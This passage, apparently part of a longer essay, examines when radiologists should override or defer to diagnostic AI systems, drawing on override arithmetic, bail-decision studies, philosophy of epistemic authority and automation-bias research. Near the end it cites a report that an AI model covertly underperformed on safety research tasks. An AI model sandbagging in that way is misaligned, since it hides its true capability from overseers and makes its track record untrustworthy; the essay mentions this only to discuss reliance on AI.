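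The successful doctor might object that her evidence was clearly better. Millar and Kerr answer that both sides in an expert disagreement tend to have reasons that seem obvious to them, so it is little help for her to say that her evidence was clear. They are right that feeling sure proves nothing in a single case. But doctors may be right more often when they feel sure, or when they feel sure for a particular kind of reason, and someone could check whether they are.

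### When an override helps

If the hospital always follows the system, it gets 900 of the 1,000 answers right. The system and the radiologist disagree in 340 cases, and the system is right in 270 of those, or 79%. If she overrides it in 100 disagreements picked at random, she will be right in about 21 of them and wrong in 79, and the total falls to about 841. If she chooses her 100 overrides well enough to be right in 60, she removes 60 of the system's errors and adds 40 of her own, so the total rises to 920. With *n* overrides, of which a share *q* are right, the number of correct answers is

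900 + *n* × (2*q* − 1).

Overrides therefore help only if the radiologist is right in more than half of them. She doesn't need to be more accurate than the system overall, or even right in most disagreements.

To reach 920, she would still have to be remarkably good at judging when to override the system. She is right in only 70 of the 340 disagreements, and she would have to override the system in 60 of those but in only 40 of the 270 where it is right. It is more plausible that a specialist would override it 20 times and be right in 12, which would raise the total to 904.

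The threshold of one half also assumes that there are two possible answers and that both kinds of error are equally bad. If there are several possible diagnoses, the system and the radiologist can disagree and both be wrong, so an override helps on average if she is right more often than the system in cases of that kind. For the patient who thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, overriding a verdict of "harmless" to do a biopsy is worthwhile if more than 10% of such shadows turn out to be cancer, while overriding a verdict of "cancer" in order to wait is worthwhile only if more than 90% turn out to be harmless. A hospital could reasonably make the first kind of override easy and the second kind hard.

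In practice, errors are often correlated. A blurred scan is hard for everyone, and a system that learned from radiologists' past readings may repeat their mistakes. If both are wrong in 80 cases instead of 30, the system still gets 900 right and the radiologist 700, but they disagree in only 240 cases, and she is right in just 20 of them. Even if she overrode the system in exactly those 20 cases, the total would rise only to 920, compared with 970 when the errors are independent. If she made every mistake the system makes, no override could help. If they never went wrong on the same scan, they would disagree in 400 cases and she would be right in 100.

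*The Value of Context* (2024) points out that people who combine their judgement with an algorithm's need to know how far the two draw on the same information. A radiologist who thinks a shadow looks too smooth for cancer may treat this as a reason to override the system, even though it has probably already taken the smoothness into account.

The result also depends on the individual radiologist's accuracy. Millar and Kerr compare the system with the average specialist, but a radiologist who is right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the system's, will be right in about 68% of her disagreements with it. The hospital should then give her the authority, on the same principle of following the evidence.

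The system's record can also go out of date. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) notes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as the population changes, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Goodger summarises a paper that would, except in special circumstances, allow such tools in high-stakes decisions only if they are significantly better than people in the relevant domain or subdomain. Including subdomains is useful because a system could be given authority over one kind of scan but not another.

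### The broken leg

If the specialist knows a relevant fact that the system lacks, that fact counts as evidence alongside their track records. Meehl, the psychologist who compared clinicians with formulas, gave the example of a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. Based on that record alone, the chance that he will go this week is 90%, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will put it near zero. Similarly, the radiologist might know that her patient had an infection in that part of the lung a month ago, while the system has only the image.

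At the end of his 1954 book, in a passage Recht quotes, Meehl imagines a clinician who says of a case, "This one is different". Meehl would count how often the clinician is right when he says this, and ignore him if the statistical table has done better in those cases.

This test also answers the claim that successful overrides are always moral luck. Suppose the radiologist has overridden the system 100 times because of a recent infection and was right 60 times. Her record gives her an evidence-based reason to do it again. If the next override succeeds, she is no luckier than a hospital that follows the system and turns out to be right. Millar and Kerr themselves describe a good evidence-based decision as one that combines a clinician's expertise with the best outside research, which allows for such an override.

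Recht objects that judging people by their average success decides in advance whether the person or the formula wins. His proof groups individuals by the data *x* that the formula receives. Let *q*ₓ be the share of each group for whom the outcome occurs, such as the share of prisoners with the same record who break parole. If everyone with the same data must get the same prediction, and the score is averaged over all individuals, the best prediction for each group depends only on *q*ₓ and the scoring rule. Statistical methods estimate *q*ₓ from past cases, so they are hard to beat as long as the future resembles the past. The proof assumes that the person and the formula have the same data, so it does not cover someone who knows about the broken leg.

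Recht also argues that a decision's effect on the individual matters more to those affected than its effect on the average. That is true, but a patient who cares only about herself still wants to know which answer is more likely to be right about her. If nobody can point to anything that sets her apart from earlier patients, the record on those patients is her best guide. Recht himself quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who observed in 1952 that if every patient were unique, doctors could not learn from their own past patients either.

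### Whether specialists can tell when to override

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, devised a test for whether specialists have information that algorithms lack. They sort cases into groups whose members look alike to every available algorithm, and then check whether the specialist's judgements still track the truth within a group. In their definition, a group is indistinguishable if, for every algorithm *f* under consideration,

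|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ *α*

within that group. Here *X* is what the algorithm receives, *Y* is the true outcome, *α* is a small number, and the covariance (Cov) measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the specialist's judgements have a large covariance with *Y* inside such a group, she is contributing something that the algorithms do not supply. Alur and colleagues proved that a simple formula based on her judgement will then predict better within the group than any of those algorithms.

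One study compared eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. It treated the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But on the 148 X-rays (29.6%) where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists did better than every algorithm on a measure of how well answers correlate with the correct ones. A hospital could identify these X-rays in advance, since it only has to check whether all eight algorithms report a collapse.

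This is weaker evidence for overriding the algorithms than it seems. By the published percentages, 42 of the 148 patients did not have a collapsed lung. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of them but also cleared 17 patients who did have one, so following her instead of the algorithms would have produced just one more correct answer. Following the second would have produced nine fewer correct answers, and following the third would have produced one more. The radiologists could see something that the algorithms missed, but not reliably enough for their verdicts to replace the algorithms'. They might do better in a hospital, where they would know more about each patient than an X-ray shows.

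*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides in real bail decisions in a large American city. Judges there receive a prediction of whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence if released, along with a recommendation that they may override. The study compares each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the study estimates this from cases that the court assigned more or less at random to stricter and more lenient judges.

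They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. But the remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent offence while on release.

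Some judges have useful information that the algorithm lacks, but most only think they do. Letting every judge override the algorithm would increase misconduct in that city, while banning overrides would waste what the best judges know. A court would have to look at each judge's results to decide who may override. Reserving overrides for senior judges would gain little, because years of experience did not distinguish the two groups.

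Other studies also disagree on whether people override algorithms when they should. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow an algorithm when the risk score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

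A hospital would therefore have to measure how often its own radiologists are right when they override the system. This is slow, because 60 successes in 100 overrides are compatible with a true success rate from about 50% to 70%, and one radiologist might need years to reach 100. Pooling overrides from many radiologists and grouping them by the reason given, such as a recent infection, would be quicker. The hospital could also collect this evidence before giving anyone authority to override. Radiologists would record each disagreement and their reason but follow the system, and the hospital would check later who was right.

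Whoever decides between the system and the specialist has to find out which was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at one American health system. Some of its radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI system reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, they probably can't all have been right. But only 3.8% of patients whose scans the AI system had read returned for another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the system's advice, the two agreed on 54% of the later scans that there was none. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

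### Decisions with time for inquiry

Millar and Kerr's argument covers only decisions that cannot wait, such as those in an emergency room or a moving car. They consider a disagreement relatively unproblematic if there is time to compare the reasons on both sides. The radiologist looking at the shadow on the lung usually has some time to look up older scans, ask a colleague, or question the patient about infections before anyone decides on a biopsy.

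But the people conducting the inquiry may favour one side. In the ScreenTrustCAD study of breast screening, radiologists met to discuss mammograms that a radiologist or an AI system had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that when only one radiologist had flagged a mammogram, they recalled the woman for further tests in 14.2% of cases, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. When only the AI system had flagged it, they recalled the woman in 4.6% of cases, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. They evidently required much stronger signs of cancer to act on the AI system's flag than on a colleague's. This suggests that they dismissed too many of the system's flags, but the figures do not include cancers among the women they sent home, so the investigators planned to follow those women up.

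Discussion can also change the system's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how a clinician's arguments affect a language model's diagnosis. Arguing for the correct diagnosis could fix a model's error, but a plausible argument for an incorrect one could also make a model drop the right answer, and some models changed their answers more easily than others. If the radiologist tells such a system about the infection and its answer then changes to match hers, the cause may be the missing fact or merely her insistence. The hospital should save the system's first answer, because the system's track record is based on answers it gave without her help.

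A specialist who disagrees with the system may change her mind. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial mistakes. They also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, but when they kept their own diagnosis, it was more often right than wrong. This gives some reason to let specialists reconsider before anyone decides whose answer stands.

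Looking into a disagreement also takes other people's time. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that when an AI system replaced one of the two people who normally read each mammogram, the number of cases in which someone had to settle a disagreement rose by 142% at one British centre and 22% at another. The total workload still fell, so the centres had time for the extra discussions. A clinic with one doctor may have nobody to ask, so even when the patient can wait, it would need a rule about whose answer stands.

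### The paradox of the unexplained decision

Millar and Kerr see a paradox in their own argument. A hospital gives the system authority because of the evidence, but if the system's workings are too complex for anyone to follow, nobody has evidence that explains why it gave a particular patient a particular diagnosis. When the system is wrong, the hospital can cite only its track record, while everyone can see that a human expert gave better advice and was ignored. Millar and Kerr imagine that this would drive people back to doctors like Gregory House, the brilliant and insubordinate diagnostician of the television series. One of them admits to being deeply sympathetic, but they concede that sympathy is a weak argument if the system is right nine times out of ten.

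Evidence can support a policy without explaining each result. A pharmacist who recommends acetaminophen may not know why it failed to bring down one patient's fever, but the recommendation was still a good one. Specialists cannot always explain their judgements fully either, as Millar and Kerr argued when they compared machine expertise with human skill.

The missing explanation does make it harder to know whether the record applies. A doctor who understands why a drug works can predict that it will be dangerous for someone whose liver cannot break it down, even if the trials included no such patient. Millar and Kerr note in a footnote that once nobody can follow a system's reasoning, its success rate is the only evidence left. That rate applies to patients like those in the record. If the radiologist's patient has had part of a lung removed and almost nobody in the record had, the rate is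 weak evidence about her, and the radiologist cannot inspect the system's reasoning instead. The paradox therefore weakens the argument when the patient is unusual, but not when she is ordinary.

### Kuflik's two complaints

Kuflik, who thinks people may defer to a computer but must keep oversight of it, considers two objections to putting computers in control. One is that their designers are finite and fallible, which limits how reliable a machine they can build. The other is that people should do some things for themselves, even if a computer would do them better.

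The full essay, which Weckert (2007) reprinted in *Computer Ethics*, gives examples of designers' fallibility from the software of the time. Engineers who analysed one 100-line module found 38 million possible paths through it, far more than they could test. In 1960, an American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty because its radar had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system's behaviour. A second program may not catch the errors of the first, because independent teams often make the same mistakes.

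If the hospital has a long record of a system's results, that record already reflects most of the effects of its designers' failings. A system that is right 90% of the time achieves that despite those failings, and the people who train radiologists are fallible too. The designers' fallibility is a stronger objection when it leads to failures too rare to show up in testing. A system that makes a gross error in one of every 500 scans on average has about a 14% chance of passing a test of 1,000 scans without one.

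Kuflik would allow overrides only in certain situations. If a plane under computer control is heading for a mountain, the pilot should take over, ideally after someone else has confirmed what he sees, even if the computer flies better than he does overall. But he should not take over merely because he thinks he can save 5% of the fuel. Kuflik argues that a machine that is more reliable overall need not be more reliable in every situation that people can reliably identify, which fits the override calculation. In a hospital, radiologists could overrule the system if it had rated a metal clip as a tumour or read the wrong patient's scan, once a colleague had confirmed the error. They would need enough practice to notice such errors, and Kuflik warns that people who rely on computers until they lose touch with the experience behind the programs will magnify their own fallibility.

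Kuflik illustrates the complaint about things people should do for themselves by imagining a program that knows your friends and family so well that it always chooses and orders the perfect birthday present. The presents would please them more, but would no longer show any thought on your part. He adds that it makes no sense to hand a crossword to a faster computer, because the point of a crossword is to solve it yourself.

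Reading scans is not like this for the patient, who wants to know whether she has cancer and gains nothing from a radiologist's effort if the answer is wrong. It may be a little like this for the radiologist. In another essay in Weckert's collection, the philosopher James Lenman argues that people need to contribute to meeting one another's needs, and that machines that do everything for us may be a dubious blessing. That is a reason to care what happens to radiologists if their work disappears, but a radiologist could not decently give it to a patient whose cancer she had missed.

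The complaint has more force when the patient wants a person's attention as well as a correct answer. A doctor's telling someone that she has cancer, or a therapist's listening to a grieving client, would lose part of its value if a program did it, even with better-chosen words. The complaint also applies to the patient's own share of the decision. If a system chose for her between a biopsy and six months of waiting, it might guess correctly what she would have wanted, but she would not have made the choice herself.

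## How far a specialist should defer in forming a judgement

A hospital can let an expert system make the final decision about a biopsy, but it can't decide what the radiologist believes about the shadow on the scan. Her belief still matters, because the patient may ask her how worried to be, and a surgeon may ask how sure the diagnosis is. If she thought the shadow was a scar and then learned that the system had rated it as cancer, she could keep her view, drop it, or settle somewhere in between. To defer is to adopt another's judgement because they are reliable, not because one has checked their reasons. Philosophers disagree about how far one should defer. They mostly discuss laypeople and human experts, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a trained radiologist and a machine.

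### Authority and the track-record argument

A source that deserves this kind of deference is an epistemic authority ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, defines a source A as an authority for a person S, in a given field and at a given time, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach a goal such as knowledge, and if A can do so because A is much better placed to reach it. A quack whom S trusts is not an authority, because S's belief about him is false. The gap must also be large, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority also differs from expertise. Most parents are authorities on simple algebra for their young children without being experts, and an expert who cannot or will not help a person is not an authority for them.

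A system that reads 90% of scans correctly could be an authority for a radiologist who reads 70% correctly, but probably not for her colleague who reads 88% correctly.

According to the preemption view, an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends this view with an argument from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Suppose the radiologist knows that the system is right more often than she is. If she gives her own reasons any weight, they will sometimes lead her to overrule the system, and in those cases she will usually be wrong. She would therefore do best to give them no weight. In a passage that Jäger quotes, Raz writes that when he endorses the authority's judgement, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority".

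On the rival total evidence view, an authority's verdict is a strong reason that one should weigh together with one's own reasons. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann gives an example of how this can go wrong. An authority thinks a claim is 55% likely to be true, while a layperson puts it at 10%. The layperson considers the authority twice as trustworthy, so gives the authority's figure twice the weight and arrives at 40%. The layperson still thinks the claim is probably false, although the authority thinks it is probably true.

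Jennifer Lackey, who defends the total evidence view, answers that people could give the authority's verdict so much weight that they always accept it. Grundmann calls this ad hoc. But the weights can follow from the two track records, so nobody has to choose them to get that result. As in the earlier example, if a system is right 90% of the time, a radiologist is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the system is right in 79% of their disagreements. The radiologist should therefore accept the system's answer whenever they disagree, unless she knows something more about the case. When the two agree, they are right 95% of the time, so her own reading should affect how sure she is, even though it does not change which answer she should accept.

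If she replaced her own reasons with the system's verdict, she would be 90% sure whether or not she and the system agreed, when she should be 79% sure if they disagree and 95% sure if they agree. A surgeon considering removing part of the lung without a biopsy would want to know which of those two figures applied.

The numbers change if the system and the radiologist tend to make the same mistakes. If both are wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases instead of 30, the system is right in 89% of the cases where they agree and 92% of those where they disagree. Her reading then adds almost no information to the system's answer, and she can be about 90% sure of that answer whether or not she agrees with it. So whether her own reasons should count depends largely on whether they contain information the system has not already used.

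### When the better judge already has your evidence

Grundmann's other argument for preemption relies on this kind of overlap. Someone asks for the sum of 175,998 and 22,453, and Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, answers "198,451" within seconds. If you then do the sum yourself and get a different result, you have almost certainly made a mistake. If you get the same result, your answer doesn't change. Grundmann concludes that you should not use your own calculation in either case. He compares the calculation to the way an object looks when you know it is under a red lamp. The object still looks red, but that is no longer evidence that it is red.

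The argument works because Bryan has all the evidence you have. Grundmann makes this a condition in *Preemptive Authority*, where the expert's verdict does not replace reasons that the layperson has grounds to think the expert lacks. Hexsel defends a version with the same exception in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. Grundmann thinks laypeople can usually assume an expert has considered whatever they would think of, which seems fair when a schoolgirl puzzled by relativity theory defers to Einstein. It is a poor assumption about a system that receives only an image. If the radiologist knows about a recent infection, she can be certain the system did not take it into account.

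Jäger retells a story by the philosopher J. M. Bocheński that shows how awkward it is not to know whether an authority has considered one's reasons. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński carefully planned a long flight that passed one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the tour by heart, told him that this was nonsense, that 5,500 feet was enough, and that he should take a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane without answering and took off, and Bocheński eventually followed. He could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons and rejected them or had never thought of them. The radiologist is in a similar position when her reason is something in the image, such as the shadow's smooth edge, because she can find out what data the system received but not how it processed them.

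### Machines as authorities

Philosophers usually assume that an authority has beliefs and passes them on by telling people things. Current machines probably have no beliefs, but the philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that some of them can still be authorities. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), his reason is that people relate to such systems much as they do to human authorities, in that the system has knowledge they lack, they cannot follow how it reaches its answers, and they defer to it.

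According to *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025), Hauswald saw three ways to deal with this resemblance: deny that the machines are authorities, grant that they have beliefs after all, or change the definition of an authority. He changed the definition. On his account, a user defers to a system by treating its outputs as signs of the truth, strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude they suggest.

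Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition makes a tree's rings an authority on its age. He would keep the old definition and reason about a machine *as if* it were a person giving testimony, unless some difference between the two matters to the question. Bell is probably right that Hauswald's definition is too broad, but his example also shows that the radiologist's problem depends little on the word "authority". A forester who guesses a tree's age from its girth and then counts the rings should replace the guess with the count rather than average the two, whether or not anyone calls the rings an authority.

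Someone can accept machines as authorities without accepting preemption. Hauswald (2018) argued in *Epistemic Deference* that proper deference requires an active and critical attitude that conflicts with preemption.

### Lange's objections and his four conditions

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees with Hauswald that some systems may be authorities, but argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine. Any authority can miss something that the person deferring to it knows. Lange thinks a machine's impressive record and hidden workings encourage people to assume that its output already reflects their reasons. The radiologist might disregard the infection because she assumes such a good system must have allowed for it.

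Lange also fears that people will be unable to tell when their authority has gone wrong, a problem Lackey had raised for human authorities. Someone who grows up among white supremacists may trust their leaders, and if the leaders' word replaces all his own reasons, he has no grounds left for criticising them. Jäger replies that such leaders do not really know better and so are not authorities, but he admits that this is no help to someone who can't see it. Lange thinks a machine's failures are harder to detect, because machines do not show the hesitation or faulty reasoning by which people recognise a bad expert. A hospital is better placed than Lackey's believer, since biopsies will show whether many of the system's alarms were false, although they will not reveal cancers in patients it never flagged.

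His remaining objection is that a doctor who gives up her own reasons may have none to replace them, because many systems give a verdict without an explanation. A system's good track record is itself a reason to believe its verdict, so her belief need not be less likely to be true. But she would have less to tell the patient and would be less likely to notice a mistake.

Lange therefore proposes a version of the total evidence view, in which the radiologist should defer to the system by default but withhold or reconsider her deference if any of four conditions holds. The table shows how these conditions apply to the shadow on the lung.

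| Condition for withholding deference | Example | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the system's validated domain | The patient is twelve, and the hospital has tested the system only on adults | The hospital, in advance |
| There are signs of bias or recurring errors | An audit finds that the system often mistakes old tuberculosis scars for cancer | The hospital, from past results |
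| A comparable authority disagrees | A second system with an equally good record rates the shadow as harmless | Software, for each scan |
| The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider | The patient had an infection in that part of the lung a month ago | The radiologist, for each patient |

When the radiologist disagrees with the system, she is not a comparable authority, because her record is much worse. But her reading becomes important when two equally good systems disagree with each other. If their errors are independent, the two verdicts cancel out, and her reading, which is right 70% of the time, is the best evidence available.

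The infection should change the specialist's mind about the shadow, but she should not simply return to her first opinion. Suppose the system puts the chance of cancer at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, and a recent infection in the same place is three times as common among patients with harmless shadows as among patients with cancer. The odds then fall to 1 to 2, and the chance of cancer to 33%. She can now think the shadow is probably harmless, as she did at first. But a frail patient who wants a biopsy if the chance of cancer is above 25% should still have one. Weighing the system's output with her own reasons therefore means starting from its figure and adjusting it for information she knows the system lacks.

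Lange presents his account as an alternative to preemption, yet on his account the radiologist should simply defer when none of the four conditions holds. Grundmann's version of preemption allows much the same exceptions. It does not apply when the radiologist has evidence that the expert lacks or when the expert goes outside the field, and it allows laypeople to take account of disagreement among experts. On most scans, the two views would lead her to the same answer. They differ more about how confident she should be, because on Grundmann's view she should not become more confident when her own reading matches the system's.

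### Using the conditions on a busy day

Lange admits that his account is demanding in practice. If the radiologist reads 60 scans a day and spends a minute on each condition for each scan, the checks will take her four hours. But the hospital can do most of this work for her. It can decide in advance which patients and scanners the system is suitable for, audit the system's errors, and program the software to flag a scan when a second system disagrees. She would then only have to ask whether she knows anything relevant about the patient that the system was not given. That takes a few seconds if she already knows the patient's history. Finding and reading the history takes longer, and she may be tempted to skip this when the system's answer looks plausible.

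Lange concludes that few current systems fully qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field and continuing checks on its reliability, and its users would need a way to notice when one of the conditions applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and give doctors a way to question odd results.

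He also argues that his account would help specialists keep their skills, since they must stay alert for reasons not to defer. That is doubtful if the radiologist looks at the system's rating first and only checks for exceptions, because she would get little practice in reading scans. She could instead write down her own reading before she sees the rating, then form her belief from both. This would also help her colleagues. If she has moved her opinion towards the system's, a surgeon who hears that both suspect cancer will think there are two reasons for the diagnosis when there is mostly one.

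### Whether people know when to depart from a better judge

A preemptionist can reply that people who weigh their own reasons are bad at judging when those reasons should outweigh the authority's judgement. Lackey suggests following the authority unless one is certain it is wrong. Grundmann answers that certainty is a poor guide, drawing on the psychologist David Dunning's work on how people misjudge their own competence. According to Dunning, people feel confident when they can give reasons for an answer, when it comes easily, and when it fits what they already believe. Someone who knows very little about the subject can meet all of these conditions.

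Grundmann uses the Monty Hall puzzle as an example. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car behind it. The host opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. On average, 85% of people in experiments stay with their first choice because they think the chances are equal, but switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. Someone who rejected the mathematicians' answer whenever it seemed plainly wrong would lose more often. Hexsel adds that a layperson's confidence that an authority is wrong often comes from ignorance of the field.

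A radiologist knows her field, so these findings do not apply directly to her. Grundmann himself says that whether exceptions like Lackey's would help is an empirical question. Still, training alone does not make someone good at judging when to override a system. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm. Lange's condition about evidence that the system probably did not use is also easy to abuse, because nearly every patient has some feature that the system was not given, and a doctor who dislikes its answer can usually find one.

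The preemptionist's reply is strong against a doctor who departs from the system because she feels sure, but much weaker against one who adjusts its figure for an infection whose effect on the odds is known from earlier patients. The second doctor is not relying on her confidence. The hospital could give its radiologists a list of such facts and their effects, but if it knows an effect well enough to list, it could usually build that fact into the system too. The radiologist would then mostly be adding facts that are too rare or too new for anyone to have measured, which she can weigh only by judgement. The preemptionist's worry applies again to these facts, though a rough adjustment for a fact that clearly matters will often be better than none.

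### The denial that machines have expertise

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI systems are not experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. In their view, a person who uses such a system properly forms a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer would then be owed to the radiologist and the system working together.

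Mizrahi argues against treating large language models as authorities for two reasons. First, if they are "bullshit machines", they do not deserve the respect due to an authority. Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Second, an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it tells people and be held accountable for it, which language models cannot do.

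Even if these critics are right that no machine is an expert, the radiologist still has a system that is right 90% of the time, which is all the track-record argument requires. A thermometer doesn't understand fever or take responsibility for its readings, but a doctor who feels a child's forehead and then reads 39.5 °C should believe the thermometer. A program that doesn't care about the truth can likewise be right very often, and a hospital can measure how often. Majszak and Sartori (2026) write in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the comparison with human experts was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They also think that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

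If machines lack expertise, however, other arguments for preemption would be weaker. Grundmann's assumes that the authority has considered the evidence of the person who defers, which is harder to assume about something that does not understand the subject. The philosopher Arnon Keren argues, as Jäger reports, that a person who tells you something invites your trust, and that accepting means lowering your guard and setting your own reasons aside. A machine that cannot vouch for anything cannot invite trust in this way. So the radiologist would have less reason to assume that the system has taken into account everything she knows, but just as much reason to believe its answer when she has nothing to add.

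The idea of a hybrid expert is more useful to the patient than to the radiologist. If the radiologist and the system count as one expert, the patient should trust the reading they produce together, but the radiologist still has to decide how much weight to give the system's rating.

Jäger's requirement that an authority be prepared to help may matter more in practice than whether the system understands anything. A program that only rates scans meets it in a thin sense, by returning a rating for every scan. It is harder to assume that the large language models that now do much longer pieces of work meet it, because OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. A track record is good evidence about the next patient only if the system performs as well for her as it did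 in the recorded cases.

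## Automation bias

An expert system that reads scans better than a radiologist will still sometimes be wrong, and she may make the same mistake. Automation bias is relying on a system's output more than the evidence of its reliability warrants. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, the system rates a surgical clip as a tumour, and the radiologist orders a biopsy although the clip is clearly visible on the image. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, such as a small tumour behind the heart that the radiologist would have noticed on her own. Errors of omission are probably harder to guard against, because a wrong recommendation at least gives her a claim to check.

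### Mistakes that are not bias

People can follow a system into a mistake without being biased. In the earlier example, the system is right nine times in ten and the radiologist seven times in ten. If she cannot tell which of their disagreements are the exceptions where she is right, her best policy is always to follow the system, even though she will give up a correct answer for a wrong one in 70 of 1,000 cases. Ordering a biopsy of the surgical clip would show bias, because anyone who looked could tell that the system was wrong.

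Researchers can rarely observe whether someone's reliance was reasonable, so they often count how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates in front of them. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum required for direct DNA sequencing. In about 7% of the aided estimates, a specialist who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong figure from the system. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

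The radiologist who sensibly follows the better system also gives up a correct answer in 7% of cases. A 7% rate therefore doesn't show that anyone relied on a system too much, and the pathologists did better overall with the system than without it. Some of the pathologists would probably have changed their answers anyway, since specialists often disagree with their own earlier judgements. Rosbach and colleagues did not have them repeat the task unaided.

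Automation bias also differs from complacency, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. A radiologist who barely glances at scans the system has cleared is complacent even if it cleared them all correctly. Automation bias concerns what she concludes or does. The two overlap in errors of omission, such as when she misses a tumour because she paid too little attention to a scan the system had wrongly cleared.

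### The flight-simulator experiments

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about it in the 1990s. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment they published with Mark Burdick in 1999. Participants monitored simple gauges while doing a tracking task, with an automated aid to help them. Thirty-nine of the 40 acted on wrong instructions from the aid, although they could have checked other indications that contradicted the instructions. This is better evidence of bias than a count of switches from right to wrong, because the participants had a way to tell when the aid was wrong.

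In a further study in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required people in computerised flight simulations to justify their strategies and results. This accountability reduced both kinds of error and improved overall performance. Cummings worries that in real work, people who think the machine is in charge may stop feeling accountable, so that the computer becomes what she calls a "moral buffer" between them and the consequences of their actions. If a hospital told its radiologists that they no longer had to answer for their readings, they might check the system less carefully.

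In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and bias to how people allocate limited attention. Someone with several jobs to do gives less attention to the one that a machine handles well. This is sensible up to a point, since time spent checking a gauge that is never wrong is taken from something else. But Rosbach and colleagues note that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the system's output is difficult to check, so competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

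### Missing what the system missed

In the eye-tracking study *Automation bias in action*, ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammogram cases without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers when working alone but only 39% with the system.

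The same readers dealt better with the system's false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports an editorial by Paola Clauser, who pointed out that experienced radiologists used good judgement when the system marked something harmless but tended to miss cancers that it had not marked. A reader can look at a marked spot and decide for herself. Without a mark, she has to search the whole image as if the system were not there, which takes time that the system was supposed to save.

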